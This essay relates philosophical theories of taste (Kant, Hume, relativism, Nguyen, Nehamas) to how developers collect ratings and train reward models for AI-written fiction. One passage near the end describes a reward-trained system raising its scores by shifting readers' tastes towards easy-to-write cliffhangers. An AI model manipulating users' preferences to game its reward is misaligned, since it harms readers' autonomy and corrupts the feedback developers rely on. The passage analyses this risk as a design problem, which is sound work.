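Kant insists that a person who calls something beautiful is claiming that everyone ought to agree, not that everyone will. He explicitly refuses to rest the claim on how many people agree. If 95 of 100 readers enjoyed the plain ending, we could safely predict that the next reader will too, but we could make the same prediction about a popular wine. If only five enjoyed it, their demand for agreement could still be legitimate, though they could also be wrong to make it, because people often mistake a private attraction for disinterested pleasure. A reader who has just lost her father, for example, may be moved by the locked house for reasons that no one else shares.

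The Kant scholar Paul Guyer reads Kant's demand for everyone's agreement as a prediction about what everyone would feel in ideal circumstances. That would bring Kant close to the idealizing theories. Guyer's critics answer that this reading doesn't account for the word "ought", which Kant uses repeatedly. They then have to say what kind of "ought" it is. Most of them think it isn't a moral one, and it can't simply be the duty to believe what the evidence supports, because Kant holds that a judgment of taste can't be proved.

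Kant calls this conflict the antinomy of taste, a pair of claims that both seem true but seem to contradict each other. The thesis is that judgments of taste don't rest on concepts, because if they did, people could settle disputes about taste by proof. The antithesis is that they do rest on concepts, because otherwise people couldn't quarrel about taste and would only note that they differ.

Kant's solution is to distinguish two kinds of concept. A definite concept, like that of a square, comes with marks that anyone can check. Judgments of taste rest instead on an indefinite concept, the idea of whatever underlies both the object and the people who perceive it, beyond the reach of the senses. Nobody can know anything about this, so it supplies no proofs. The distinction removes the contradiction, but the indefinite concept can't help anyone find out who is right, and Kant admits that nothing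 can make it more intelligible.

Kant's view mainly changes what a developer would ask raters. No number of votes could show that an ending is beautiful, but the developer could ask raters both whether they enjoyed it and whether they think other people ought to. If 55 of 100 readers preferred the plain ending and only ten of those 55 would blame anyone for disagreeing, most of the votes for it express a personal liking, like a taste for Canary wine. The developer could also leave out raters with a stake in the result. Answers to the second question would still record what people demand of others without showing that any of those demands is justified.

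### Ratings as measurements of a hidden quality

A realist can make more use of votes. If an ending has a quality of its own, a rating is like a reading from an imperfect thermometer:

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \text{rater's leniency} + \text{error}$$

The leniency term allows for people who give everything high marks. Averaging over many raters cancels much of the error, and it works better if more reliable raters get more weight. When the errors are independent, a rater whose errors are typically half as large should get four times the weight. For votes between two endings, the ideal weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). That is about 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, and zero for one who guesses.

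The Bradley–Terry model also gives each text a hidden score, but that score only summarizes how people vote, whereas on the realist's model most voters can be wrong.

In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an influential method for estimating how reliable each rater is when there is no answer key. In a simple version, the developer takes the majority's choice on each pair as a provisional answer, scores raters by how often they match these answers, and gives the high scorers more weight. This may change some of the answers, so the developer repeats the process until nothing changes. It works well if most raters do better than chance and make their mistakes independently. With 101 such raters, each right 60% of the time, even a simple majority is right about 98% of the time.

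Raters who share a bias don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose five people judge ten pairs of endings, and the longer ending is better in six. Three always choose the longer ending, and the other two always choose the better one.

| Raters | Choices that are right | Choices that match the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Three who pick the longer ending | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Two who pick the better ending | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

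The method rates the biased raters as more reliable than the accurate ones. A perfect record would earn an infinite weight, so suppose the developer caps estimated reliability at 95%. The three biased raters then get a weight of about 2.9 each and the two accurate ones 0.4 each. Where the two groups disagree, a vote of three to two becomes a weighted vote of about eleven to one for the worse ending. Hiring more people with the same bias would make the system even more confident.

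No analysis of these votes alone could reveal the mistake, because the five raters would have cast the same votes if longer endings were always better and the other two raters had been wrong four times. To find it, the developer needs information from another source.

Sibley's villagers suggest one source. The developer could give the raters pairs of equally long endings, one with muddled imagery, and repeat the pairs a week later. If the three who go by length choose at random, and the other two make the same choices both times, then those two are noticing something that the majority misses. Like the key in Hume's cask, this result would show only that they had detected something real. To find out whether what they detected makes an ending worse, the realist needs some judgments of merit that she trusts on other grounds.

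### Where a realist and a follower of Hume part

Up to this point, a realist and a follower of Hume would want much the same data. Both would look for experienced, attentive raters with no stake in the result, test them with planted flaws and have them read everything twice. Both would let such raters overrule a careless majority. The realist would do this because good critics detect beauty more accurately, and the follower of Hume because their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

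The realist and the follower of Hume may train a model differently when good critics disagree. Suppose that six of ten critics prefer the plain ending and four the ornate one, even after discussing it. Suppose also that the realist estimates from other pairs that each critic is right 70% of the time, independently, and has no prior reason to favour either ending. The odds that the plain ending is better are then (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to one, which is a probability of 84%. She would train the model to lean towards the plain ending and look for more critics to reduce the uncertainty. A follower of Hume who attributed the split to temperament would see no uncertainty to reduce, and would teach the model that both endings are good.

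They also differ, at least in principle, when all ten critics agree. For a follower of Hume, if the ten are true judges, their agreement is the standard, and there is nothing further for them to be wrong about. A realist can still suspect a blind spot that all ten share, like the three raters' weakness for length. But she would need evidence of it that didn't come from anyone's response to the ending, and nobody has yet found a way to measure beauty directly. Until someone does, she would train the AI on the unanimous verdict, as the follower of Hume would.

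## Truth that varies with the judge

When ten good critics split six to four over the two endings, a realist who thinks one ending is better must say that at least four of the critics are wrong. A follower of Hume can say that nobody is wrong, but only because he treats their verdicts as feelings, which can't be true or false. Some philosophers want to say instead that the critics really disagree and that both sides have said something true.

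The idea is easiest to see with food. Ann thinks sardines are tasty and Ben thinks they aren't. Both have eaten them several times, and neither had a cold. Most people would say that Ann and Ben disagree and that neither has made a mistake. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, a paper he gave in London in 2003, named such cases and showed why they are puzzling. Three plausible claims about Ann and Ben seem to conflict:

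1. There is a single claim, that sardines are tasty, which Ann believes and Ben denies.
2. Neither Ann nor Ben has made a mistake.
3. It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true.

If sardines are tasty, Ben believes something untrue, so by claim 3 he has made a mistake. If they aren't, Ann has. Either way someone has made a mistake, which contradicts claim 2. The argument assumes that a claim is true for everyone or for no one. Nothing in it is specific to food, so it would also rule out faultless disagreement about the two endings.

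Realists accept the argument and reject claim 2. Kölbel objects that they can't explain a distinction people make all the time. If two people count the chairs in a room and get different numbers, they assume that at least one of them miscounted, but people don't assume there has been a mistake when they disagree about sardines. A milder realist can say that neither Ann nor Ben reasoned badly, although one of them has a false belief. Kölbel finds this hard to understand, because it means that a fully informed person can use the right method flawlessly and still reach a false belief. Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that the sort of faultless disagreement people have about taste is compatible with realism.

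MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) raises another problem for realists. People who have tried a food call it tasty if they like it, and someone who hates durian would sound bizarre wondering whether it might be tasty. But everyone knows that people like very different foods. If tastiness were independent of anyone's tastes, each person's liking would be a poor guide to it, and people ought to hesitate to call a food tasty, as they hesitate to call something green when others see it as red.

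### Contextualism: each speaker reports a personal standard

Contextualists reject claim 1. They think "tasty" works like "local". If someone in Anchorage calls a bar local and someone in Savannah says it isn't, they can both be right, because each means local to where he is. Likewise, Ann means that sardines taste good to her, and Ben means that they don't taste good to him.

Contextualism explains why neither speaker is mistaken, but on this view they no longer seem to disagree. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, imagines John saying that he is a doctor and Mary answering "No, I'm not a doctor!" Her "no" is out of place because John was talking about himself. If contextualism were right, Ben's "No, they aren't tasty" should be just as strange, but it isn't.

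Contextualists can reply that Ann is speaking about a group that includes Ben, so "tasty" means "tasty to us". Lasersohn tests this reply with an example in which Mary says a roller coaster isn't fun and John says it is. If "fun" means fun for both of them, John's answer is absurd, since Mary knows she isn't enjoying herself. If it means fun for most people in some larger group, a survey could settle their disagreement, but no survey will convince Mary that the ride is fun.

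Barker (2013), in *Negotiating Taste*, offers contextualists a better reply. Perhaps Ann and Ben disagree about the conversation itself, for example about how good a food has to be before they will call it tasty. People sometimes argue this way about whether a man of average height counts as tall. On Barker's view, we then don't need to make truth relative to a judge. This seems right for two cooks planning a menu, who need a common standard. It fits Ann and Ben less well, because they keep disagreeing even though they can see that they will never share a standard. Also, a friend who reports that Ann thinks sardines are tasty and Ben thinks they aren't is reporting a disagreement about sardines, not about the word "tasty".

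In a further objection, Kölbel imagines a woman who believes on Monday that Matisse is a better painter than Picasso and that she prefers Matisse. She spends Tuesday looking at paintings and changes her mind. On Wednesday she will want to say that her belief about the painters was false but her belief about her preference was true. She can't say this if the two beliefs were the same.

### Relativism: one claim, many judges

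Relativists keep claims 1 and 2 and revise the third. Semantics, the study of meaning, already treats truth as relative in some ways. "Ann is asleep" is one sentence with one meaning, but it is true at some times and false at others. It also depends on the "world", a complete way things could be, since Ann might have stayed up. Lasersohn adds a judge:

$$\text{“}x\text{ is tasty” is true at time } t,\text{ world } w \text{ and judge } j \iff j \text{ likes the taste of } x \text{ at } t \text{ in } w$$

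Ann affirms exactly what Ben denies, because the judge isn't part of what the sentence means. Their claims contradict each other in the usual sense, since no single judge, time and world could make both true. But each claim is true when the person making it is the judge. Changing the judge makes no difference to the truth of a sentence like "This chili contains pork". Kölbel proposed a similar view and rewrote claim 3 to fit it. In his version, it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from one's own perspective.

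Lasersohn observes that people usually judge from their own perspective but can take someone else's. A father who has taken his two-year-old on a merry-go-round may say that the ride was fun, meaning fun for the child. A language model that tells Ann which ending is better should presumably do the same, with Ann as the judge.

MacFarlane thinks this is not enough, because people take back what they said when their tastes change. As a boy, he told his mother that fish sticks were tasty. He no longer likes them and thinks he was wrong. If the boy's taste settled whether his claim was true, then the claim was true and the adult has nothing to retract. MacFarlane therefore makes truth depend on who is assessing the claim and when. The boy was entitled to make the claim because he liked fish sticks, but the adult should withdraw it because he no longer does.

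Wright's *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge* (2016) describes a simpler version, in which the speaker's own standards always determine whether he spoke truly, so anyone can say that both Ann and Ben are right. Wright notes that this is fairly close to what most people mean by relativism ("your truth" and "my truth"), although MacFarlane doesn't count it as relativism. On MacFarlane's version, Ann can't say that Ben is right about sardines, because each of them is wrong by the other's taste.

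The evidence from retraction isn't overwhelming, since many adults would just say they used to like fish sticks. MacFarlane answers that this is a different remark. He wouldn't say that fish sticks *were* tasty, because that suggests the fish sticks have changed.

A more serious difficulty is that these disagreements may lack most of what makes disagreement matter. If two friends split a restaurant bill and get different totals, each has a reason to check the sum. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that the disagreements relativists claim to save never give either side a reason to revise a belief.

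Kölbel's answer draws on the philosopher Huw Price's argument that a community would be badly off if its members never took disagreement as a sign of error. They would stop arguing, and so stop pooling what they know. Kölbel agrees when the subject is chairs, but thinks a sensible language makes exceptions. Someone who believes that sardines are tasty should be inclined to eat them, and whether that is a good idea depends on her constitution, so it would be crazy to demand that everyone agree. This is a good answer for sardines but less satisfying for novels, because people who argue about a novel often change their minds and usually think they have learned something about the book.

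### Expressivism: likings that clash

An expressivist thinks Ann has voiced a liking, which she could also have done by licking her lips, and hasn't stated anything that could be true or false. A. J. Ayer defended a view like this about ethics and aesthetics in the 1930s, and concluded that people can't contradict each other about such things. Charles Stevenson thought they could still disagree in attitude. If Lizzie likes Sam and Sal hates him, their attitudes conflict even if neither has a false belief about him, and each may try to change the other's.

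This explains why people bother to argue about taste better than it explains how they talk. Ben can tell Ann "That's false", but if someone says "I like Sam!", Sal can't very well answer "You're wrong, I hate him."

The best-known difficulty comes from the philosopher Peter Geach. Someone may reason that if sardines are tasty, the children will eat them; sardines are tasty; so the children will eat them. Saying only the "if" sentence doesn't express a liking for sardines. But if "sardines are tasty" means one thing there and another when it stands alone, the conclusion doesn't follow. Simon Blackburn and others replied by working out a logic for attitudes, in which someone who accepts the first two steps and rejects the third has conflicting attitudes.

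Kölbel thinks this reply brings back the original problem. Once expressivists can use ordinary logic, they will want to accept that if sardines aren't tasty, it is a mistake to judge them tasty. The argument against faultless disagreement then works without the word "true". An expressivist could avoid this by saying that what counts as a mistake depends on each person's attitudes, but her view would then be close to relativism.

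Relativism seems to fit the way people talk about sardines best, though none of the three views fits perfectly. The choice among them hardly matters for training a model, because on all three the system should learn how a given work strikes a given person.

### What people in 19 countries thought

The philosophers' argument begins with what most people would say about disputes over taste. In the 19-country survey by Cova and colleagues, only 7% thought that exactly one side was correct in a dispute over beauty. 41% said that both sides were correct, and 52% said that neither was and that it made no sense to talk about correctness. The 7% were the least sure of their answer.

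The participants came from 25 groups of students or other adults and answered in their own languages. The share who thought only one side was correct ranged from about 5% in Europe to 22% in India and Indonesia, but this was the least popular answer in every region. The regions differed more over whether both sides were correct or neither was. In East Asia, 54% said both were, while in South America 69% said neither was. More educated people were, if anything, less likely to think that only one side was correct.

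To check whether participants would have answered this way about anything, the researchers asked 214 Americans about one of two disputes. In a dispute over whether a distant tower was round, 70% said that one person was correct and the other wasn't, compared with 13% in a dispute over a painting. But both speakers in the painting dispute said what they *found* beautiful, so both could have been right about themselves. When a separate sample saw the blunter wording "This painting is beautiful" and "No, this painting is not beautiful at all", the figure rose to 23%. The first wording therefore exaggerated how many people reject a common standard, but a large majority still rejected one with the second wording.

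These results count against the claim that realism is common sense, but, as Cova and colleagues say, they don't show that realism is false. They also don't favour any one of its rivals, because "both are correct" fits contextualism and at least the simpler kind of relativism, "neither" fits expressivism, and which answer people prefer depends on where they live. The survey also didn't ask about lopsided comparisons, such as Ogilby with Milton.

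### A score for each reader

If truth in matters of taste varies with the judge, a reward model should give each text *x* a score *r*(*x*, *j*) for each reader *j*. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to each reader separately, using that reader's scores instead of the pooled ones.

No reader votes often enough to train a whole model on her votes alone. One solution is to learn a few qualities of texts from everybody's votes, then learn from each reader's votes only how much she cares about each quality. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025) proposes a model of this kind.

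Suppose the model has learned two qualities, clarity and imagery. The plain ending scores 2 for clarity and 0 for imagery, and the ornate one scores 1 and 2. The table shows the results for two readers who care about different things.

| Reader | Weight on clarity | Weight on imagery | Plain ending's score | Ornate ending's score | Chance of preferring plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 75% |
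| Ben | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 18% |

For a new reader, the system has to estimate only two weights, which takes far fewer votes than training a model. If she has cast almost no votes, it can start with the average weights of a group she resembles. Group averages also require less data and reveal less about any one person, but they misrepresent members with unusual tastes. A reader's few votes may partly reflect haste or mood, which the system has to avoid mistaking for her own taste.

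A model can also respect differences between readers without fitting a score to each one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguished three aims for a model that serves people with different values. It could show the range of reasonable answers, which here means offering both endings. It could be steerable, and write for lovers of ornate prose when asked. Or it could match the population's distribution of preferences, and write the plain ending 55% of the time and the ornate one 45%.

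These aims have very different results for the hundred readers. If the model matches the distribution by choosing an ending at random for each reader, readers get the one they prefer only 50.5% of the time on average (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45). Always writing the plain ending would do slightly better. Matching the distribution suits a model that stands in for the public, for example in trying out a survey, but it is a poor way to write for one person. Steering the model correctly gives each reader her favourite ending, if her preference is known. Offering both endings also gives her the one she prefers, but she has to read both.

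### When the raters are split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously been public only in pooled form. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored the responses in each of 12,000 pairs. Leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

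Developers usually treat such splits as noise and train on the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of the splits by hand and concluded that most came from differences between people. Response length was a factor in about 40% of the sampled splits. Taste in the narrower sense was a factor in 14% of them in one dataset and 22% in the other. In one such case, raters chose between two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Plain errors in a response, which some raters may have missed, were a factor in 14% and 24%.

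The researchers then trained a reward model on MultiPref's majority choices and tested it on new pairs. On average, it gave the higher-scoring response a 79% chance of winning when the raters had agreed and an 80% chance when they had been split. Training on every individual vote lowered these averages to 67% and 66%, but they were still nearly equal, so a developer still couldn't tell from the scores which pairs divided people.

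This problem is separate from the Borda count and arises even with only two endings. The model may pick the right winner but doesn't learn how many readers would object.

Zhang and colleagues gave each response an average score and a spread, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done, but also used information about ties and about whether each preference was strong or slight. They measured how often a model rated a split pair as more divisive than one on which raters had agreed, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 44% to 49%. The new version scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting votes. A different version, which predicted how many raters would give each score from one to five, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but most of the problem remains. A wide spread also shows only that readers differ, not which of them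 would like the ornate ending.

With a standard prompt, a language model judge named a winner about as often when raters had split (74% of MultiPref pairs) as when they had agreed (73%). A developer who tests a personalized model against such a judge may therefore penalize it for serving people with minority tastes.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a similar weakness with a different method. They asked three people to estimate how ten readers would divide over each of 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates when the question had one right answer, but only 0.57 when several answers were acceptable. To improve the reward model, they had a single language model vote ten times on each training pair, and trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the scores when the votes were lopsided. The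 correlation rose to 0.63 for questions with several acceptable answers and barely changed for those with one. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that such votes may misrepresent real people.

### Hume's complaint about poor verdicts

Relativists hold that someone who sincerely says Ogilby is better than Milton is saying something true by her own standards. Hume thought this judgment of the poets was absurd, and many people who wouldn't bother to argue about whether sardines taste good would agree with him.

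A relativist has two replies. One is that people can be wrong by their own standards. In Kölbel's example, a man ranks the film star Grace Kelly above another, Mai Zetterling, because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like. A reader who skimmed the ornate ending could be wrong about it in the same way. The other reply, available on MacFarlane's version, is that an admirer of Milton can call the verdict of Ogilby's admirer false, because he assesses it by his own taste. But Ogilby's admirer can say the same about the Milton admirer's verdict. This falls short of what Hume wanted, since he thought one of the two complaints was better than the other.

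The way people talk about taste gives Hume some support. Someone who gave up on *Ulysses* after forty pages can still wonder whether it is a great novel, and may well believe that it is, whereas someone who hates durian can't sensibly wonder whether it is tasty. So people accept, as Hume did, that their own reaction to a book can miss something in it, which makes "great novel" different from "tasty". Lasersohn deliberately limited his theory to words like "fun" and "tasty" and left "good" and "beautiful" open. Kölbel (2020) extends the view to aesthetic judgements, and tries to accommodate or explain away the features of those judgements that seem to count against it.

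The most promising way to extend this view is to let the judge be a standard instead of a person. Lasersohn mentions this option in a footnote because the sentence "Wine is tasty, even though no one likes it" might be true in a world where everybody has poor taste. A reader's standard could then be one that she would accept on a second reading or with more experience. That would be close to Goldman's view that a passage is good relative to ideal critics who share one kind of taste.

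Cova and colleagues mention earlier studies that suggest another limit. People generally treat disgust as subjective, but they will call a judgement of disgust true or false if the thing is disgusting enough. Perhaps they think about writing in the same way, and would accept a preference for the ornate ending as a matter of taste but call a preference for the washing-machine manual a mistake.

A developer can allow for this by splitting the score in two:

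$$r(x, j) = \text{shared part}(x) + \text{personal part}(x, j)$$

The manual would have a very low shared part, so only an extreme personal liking could lift it above either ending. The two endings would have similar shared parts, so the personal part would determine which one a reader scored higher. The shared part could be the average of all readers' scores or the joint verdict of good critics. The formula is compatible with both, but a follower of Hume would insist on the critics.

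### A taste that stays where it is

Suppose the system learns that Ann likes plain endings and writes only plain ones for her. She never sees an ornate ending to vote for, so the system can't detect whether her taste has changed. Her taste may also stay the same partly because she reads only plain endings.

In an example of MacFarlane's, Sam grew up on supermarket Red Delicious apples and signs up for a four-week tasting course. The instructor assures him that his taste in apples will be completely different by the end. If the instructor gives him four apples on the first day and asks which is tastiest, he will answer confidently from his present taste. MacFarlane uses the example against realists, who would expect Sam to be less confident. It also shows that a person can rely on his present taste while wanting to change it. A shop that learned from Sam's past purchases would keep sending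 him Red Delicious.

Part of the remedy is easy. If Ann reads fifty stories a year and the system offers her two endings for every tenth one, she compares styles five times a year, and the system can detect changes in her taste. Deciding which taste it should serve is harder. The plain ending is better by her present taste, but the ornate one may be better by the taste she might acquire. Under relativism, each verdict is true for its own judge, but that doesn't settle which of these tastes Ann should try to have.

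The opposite danger is that a system will change the reader's taste. When a score depends on both the text and the reader, the system can raise it by writing better for her or by making her easier to please. If it finds that readers who see only cliffhangers soon come to love them, and cliffhangers are easy to write, training for high scores will reward it for serving them. A developer could prevent this by always scoring texts by the taste Ann had when she signed up, but that would hold her to her old taste even more firmly. A better rule would be to score by her earlier taste unless she has asked for something else, as Sam did when he enrolled.

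## The view that judging for oneself matters more than the right verdict

On the first day of the four-week tasting course, Sam could have asked the instructor which apple was best, written down the answer and gone home. He would have had an expert's opinion, but he would not have learned to judge apples for himself, which is what people take such courses to do.

Some philosophers think choosing any of the targets discussed so far repeats this mistake, because each is a way of getting a verdict. If the value of taste lies in reaching verdicts oneself, a machine that supplied perfect ones would be like someone reading out the answers to another person's crossword.

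### Trying to be right for the sake of trying

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen starts from two habits that seem to conflict. People want their opinions about art to be right, so they reread books and argue over details, but they don't like to take anyone else's word for it. Nguyen takes whatever pills his doctor prescribes, yet he thinks there is something wrong with believing that a Thelonious Monk recording is brilliantly complex just because a jazz expert said so. If being right were what mattered, he ought to defer to the jazz expert too.

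Nguyen thinks judgments of art can be correct or incorrect. An expressivist can say that people don't defer to others about art because there is nothing to be right about, but Nguyen explains the reluctance by separating a goal from a purpose. When he climbs rocks, his goal is to reach the top and his purpose is to relax. He has to try to reach the top for the climb to clear his head, but it doesn't matter whether he succeeds. He and his spouse both try to win at board games, but neither studies strategy guides alone, because the games would stop being close. Likewise, he argues, a reader's goal is the correct judgment, but the purpose is the looking, comparing and interpreting involved in trying to reach it. In his view, adopting a critic's verdict skips that activity, as taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon skips the running.

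On Nguyen's account, readers must sincerely try to judge correctly. A reader who thought she could find anything she liked in the ornate ending would have no reason to check whether its two comparisons to the sea fit together. The account therefore works only if there is something for readers to get right, and it can be combined with Hume's view or a realist's. In *Art as a Shelter from Science*, Nguyen goes further and suggests that aesthetic properties are partly a social construct that exists because people follow the rules of appreciation.

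Kant also required people to judge for themselves, but Nguyen asks for more than a first-hand response. He imagines Brandon, who goes round museums with an audio guide. Brandon looks at every painting and detail the guide mentions and nothing else, and he accepts its judgment only when he can see the quality himself. Kate forms her own opinion of each film she watches, and sometimes condemns films she hasn't seen because she knows the studio's earlier ones. Nguyen would trust Brandon about a painting more than Kate about a film she hasn't seen. He still thinks Kate has a much richer life with art, because Brandon never decides where to look.

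The same idea suggests a new answer to the case of the reader who gave up fifty romances for ten great novels and lost pleasure overall. Nguyen had a similar experience with food. After a friend introduced him to better cooking, the fast food in his small town lost its appeal and he enjoyed less of what he ate. He thinks this part of his life improved anyway, because finding out that something is dull, and why, can be worthwhile in itself. That is plausible for someone who likes analysing meals, but someone who just misses enjoying burgers could reasonably disagree.

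### Choosing a film for tonight

A person who asks which film to watch tonight usually wants a good one, so it is sensible to rely on someone who has seen more films. Nguyen is happy to let experts suggest what to watch, because they are good at finding works that reward attention, but he objects to letting them settle what to think afterwards. If two friends disagree about the animated film *Paprika*, pointing out that 83% of critics liked it would only end the conversation, whereas they could continue it by reading a few good critics and watching the film again.

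Nguyen uses this to explain why an expert's disagreement can give someone a reason to doubt her own verdict but not a reason to adopt the expert's, because if she doubts her verdict she goes back to the work, whereas if she defers she can stop looking.

Riggle, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing*, thinks the argument could just as well support the opposite rule. If a work's value lies in engaging with it, then believing a friend who says an album is good means believing that the album is worth engaging with. That should make someone listen to it rather than stop listening. Riggle is right about verdicts people hear before they engage with a work. A reader who has heard that the plain ending is better may read it closely to find out why, but one who hears this after reading both endings may not think about them again. So Nguyen's argument supports a rule of thumb about when to accept a verdict,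 not a general ban on accepting verdicts.

Riggle also thinks opinions matter in themselves, not just the process of forming them. Someone who woke up no longer believing that A Tribe Called Quest made excellent music might feel she had lost part of herself, even if she could have fun forming the belief again. On Riggle's own account, people should judge for themselves because this lets them take part in a community whose members support one another in choosing what to value and staying open to new things. This matters for AI because a reader who discussed every novel with a chatbot might engage a great deal with the novels but take very little part in such a community.

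Nguyen accepts a simpler limit to his view, which is that some people need the verdict. His example is an art historian tracing how a style spread, who should sometimes defer to other experts. A magazine editor who has to print one of the two endings is in much the same position. So is a language model writing a story, since it has to produce some ending, and the value of the reader's own search doesn't determine which one.

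### Why universal agreement would be a loss

The Princeton philosopher Alexander Nehamas also thinks verdicts get too much attention. In *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment*, he describes finding something beautiful as a guess that it has more to offer and that spending time with it would make life better. People who agree that Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain* is a great novel still argue about what makes it great. Someone who felt she had exhausted the book might still call it beautiful, but she would no longer feel drawn to it.

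In his 2001 Tanner Lectures, *A Promise of Happiness*, Nehamas discusses Kant's view that a judgment of beauty demands everyone's agreement. The philosopher Mary Mothersill had concluded from this view that a person who sees nothing in what I find beautiful will strike me as "slightly defective". Nehamas replies that, since tastes differ everywhere, everyone would have to find everyone else defective. Making all tastes the same would solve this, but he thinks that would be worse. He says, with some discomfort, that a world where everyone loved Shakespeare for the same reasons seems to him no better than one where everyone watched *Baywatch*.

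Nehamas thinks individual character would be lost. A person's taste, if her choices fit together, is part of her style, which sets her apart from other people. If she lets a famous critic or Martha Stewart decide what she likes, she may like very good things, but she is following their taste rather than her own. Nehamas finds Norman Rockwell's paintings trite, but he respects the critic Dave Hickey's admiration for them because it fits Hickey's other choices and his democratic values. When Nehamas calls a book beautiful, he hopes some other people will come to love it too, but he doesn't want everyone to.

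This is a good reason not to aim for uniform taste, but it doesn't show that there are no true verdicts for people to agree on. Uniformity could be bad even if some verdicts are true. Agreement about merit also needn't make people alike. As Hume allowed, all hundred readers could accept that both endings are good and still have different favourites. Nehamas's fear applies best where people love the same few things for the same reasons. A single model that writes for millions of people could bring that about more easily than any critic, because it would write the books rather than only judge them.

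### Separate practices with their own standards

Dominic McIver Lopes disagrees with both the search for one standard and the focus on appreciation. In *Précis of Being for Beauty*, a summary of his book, he complains that philosophers picture the expert on beauty as a great critic. His examples include a gardener and her grandson who revived a garden, a talk-show host who started a book club, and someone who investigates the source code of video games. Each specializes in both a kind of thing and an activity involving it. Being good at taking photographs, for example, doesn't make someone good at promoting them.

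Lopes explains this with aesthetic practices. A practice is a group of people who coordinate their activities around a shared "profile", a pattern in which certain features give a thing certain aesthetic qualities. Riggle illustrates the idea with a rhyme pattern that might be ingenious in a rap song and clunky in a lyric poem. A photographer and her promoter have to work with the same profile, modernist or pictorialist, or they will get in each other's way. As people refine their skills, practices split into narrower ones.

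Lopes thinks a thing's aesthetic qualities give people reason to act because acting on them well is an achievement, a success that comes from skill. A gardener, for example, has to get the garden right, whereas Nguyen values the attempt even when it fails. Lopes also separates judging from appreciating. A beginner in mathematics may judge a proof vivid on a teacher's word before being able to appreciate it, and Lopes doesn't think this makes the judgment defective.

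On this account there are facts about quality, but they belong to practices. A photograph has its qualities because of its own features, and the practice explains why those features count. As with Walton's categories, the ornate ending might succeed in one practice and fail in another, and a reader could be wrong about whether it succeeds in either. A developer would therefore record which kind of writing each vote concerned and hire specialists in each kind. The developer would also need to match the expert to the task, since someone who edits thrillers well might be a poor judge of how to write them.

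Robert Stecker's 2019 review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises what seems the main difficulty, which is that stealing second base is an achievement in baseball but doesn't explain why baseball is worth playing. Lopes argues elsewhere in the book that taking part in aesthetic practices gives people meaning and well-being. But writers of misleading headlines also have skills, specialists and shared standards. Even if a model met those standards perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether it should write such headlines.

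### Helping a reader judge

If a reader asks an AI assistant which of the two endings is better, an assistant trained to predict what most readers prefer would name the plain one. On Nguyen's view, an assistant would often help her more by asking what the comparisons to the sea add, or by showing her a third ending for contrast, and then letting her decide. It shouldn't point out everything, or she would end up like Brandon.

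A reader who votes right after a conversation may prefer an assistant that gave her a quick verdict over one that taught her more. To test which approach better teaches readers to judge for themselves, a developer could give one group verdicts and another group questions and comparisons for a month. Both groups would then read a new story without help, and the developer would count how many in each noticed a flaw planted in it. But if a reader says she only wants an ending for a bedtime story, the assistant should write one.

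When to give an answer and when to help with the search depends on the job. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, offer a general argument for training AI systems on the standards of their roles instead of on people's preferences. Their argument has three main steps:

- People build their preferences out of values and reasons. A preference is therefore evidence of what someone cares about, and satisfying it isn't the final aim.
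- The raters who produce preference data mostly don't report what they would like for themselves. They answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, and conclude that developers are already training models to meet standards for a role, although they describe it as satisfying preferences.
- Preferences change over the years and conflict between situations, so they can't tell an assistant that works with someone for a long time what to do.

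They conclude that a general assistant should try to be a good assistant, as defined by norms that the people affected have negotiated. When a choice is hard because the options aren't really comparable, a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice without taking a side or pretending to know which option is better.

This works well for many requests about writing. A ghostwriter should write the ornate ending for a client whose style is ornate, regardless of how a reward model scores it. A writing tutor should point out the muddled sea to the student and let her fix it. A judge in a story competition has to name a winner. But this role only requires the model to give a verdict, so the developer still needs one of the earlier theories to determine what makes the verdict right.

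People may also fail to agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that when an AI system barely affects outsiders, each group can run one by its own standards. Fiction looks like an ideal case, since one reader's ornate ending harms nobody else. But if millions of people get help from a few similar models, their separate choices could make the stories available to everyone less varied, without any single user causing it.

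### How alike AI-assisted writing is

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. On average, they found the AI-assisted ones more creative and better written, with the largest gains for writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test. But the assisted stories were also more similar to one another, so each writer had a reason to accept help that made the collection less varied. All the AI ideas came from GPT-4, so the result may be partly specific to that model.

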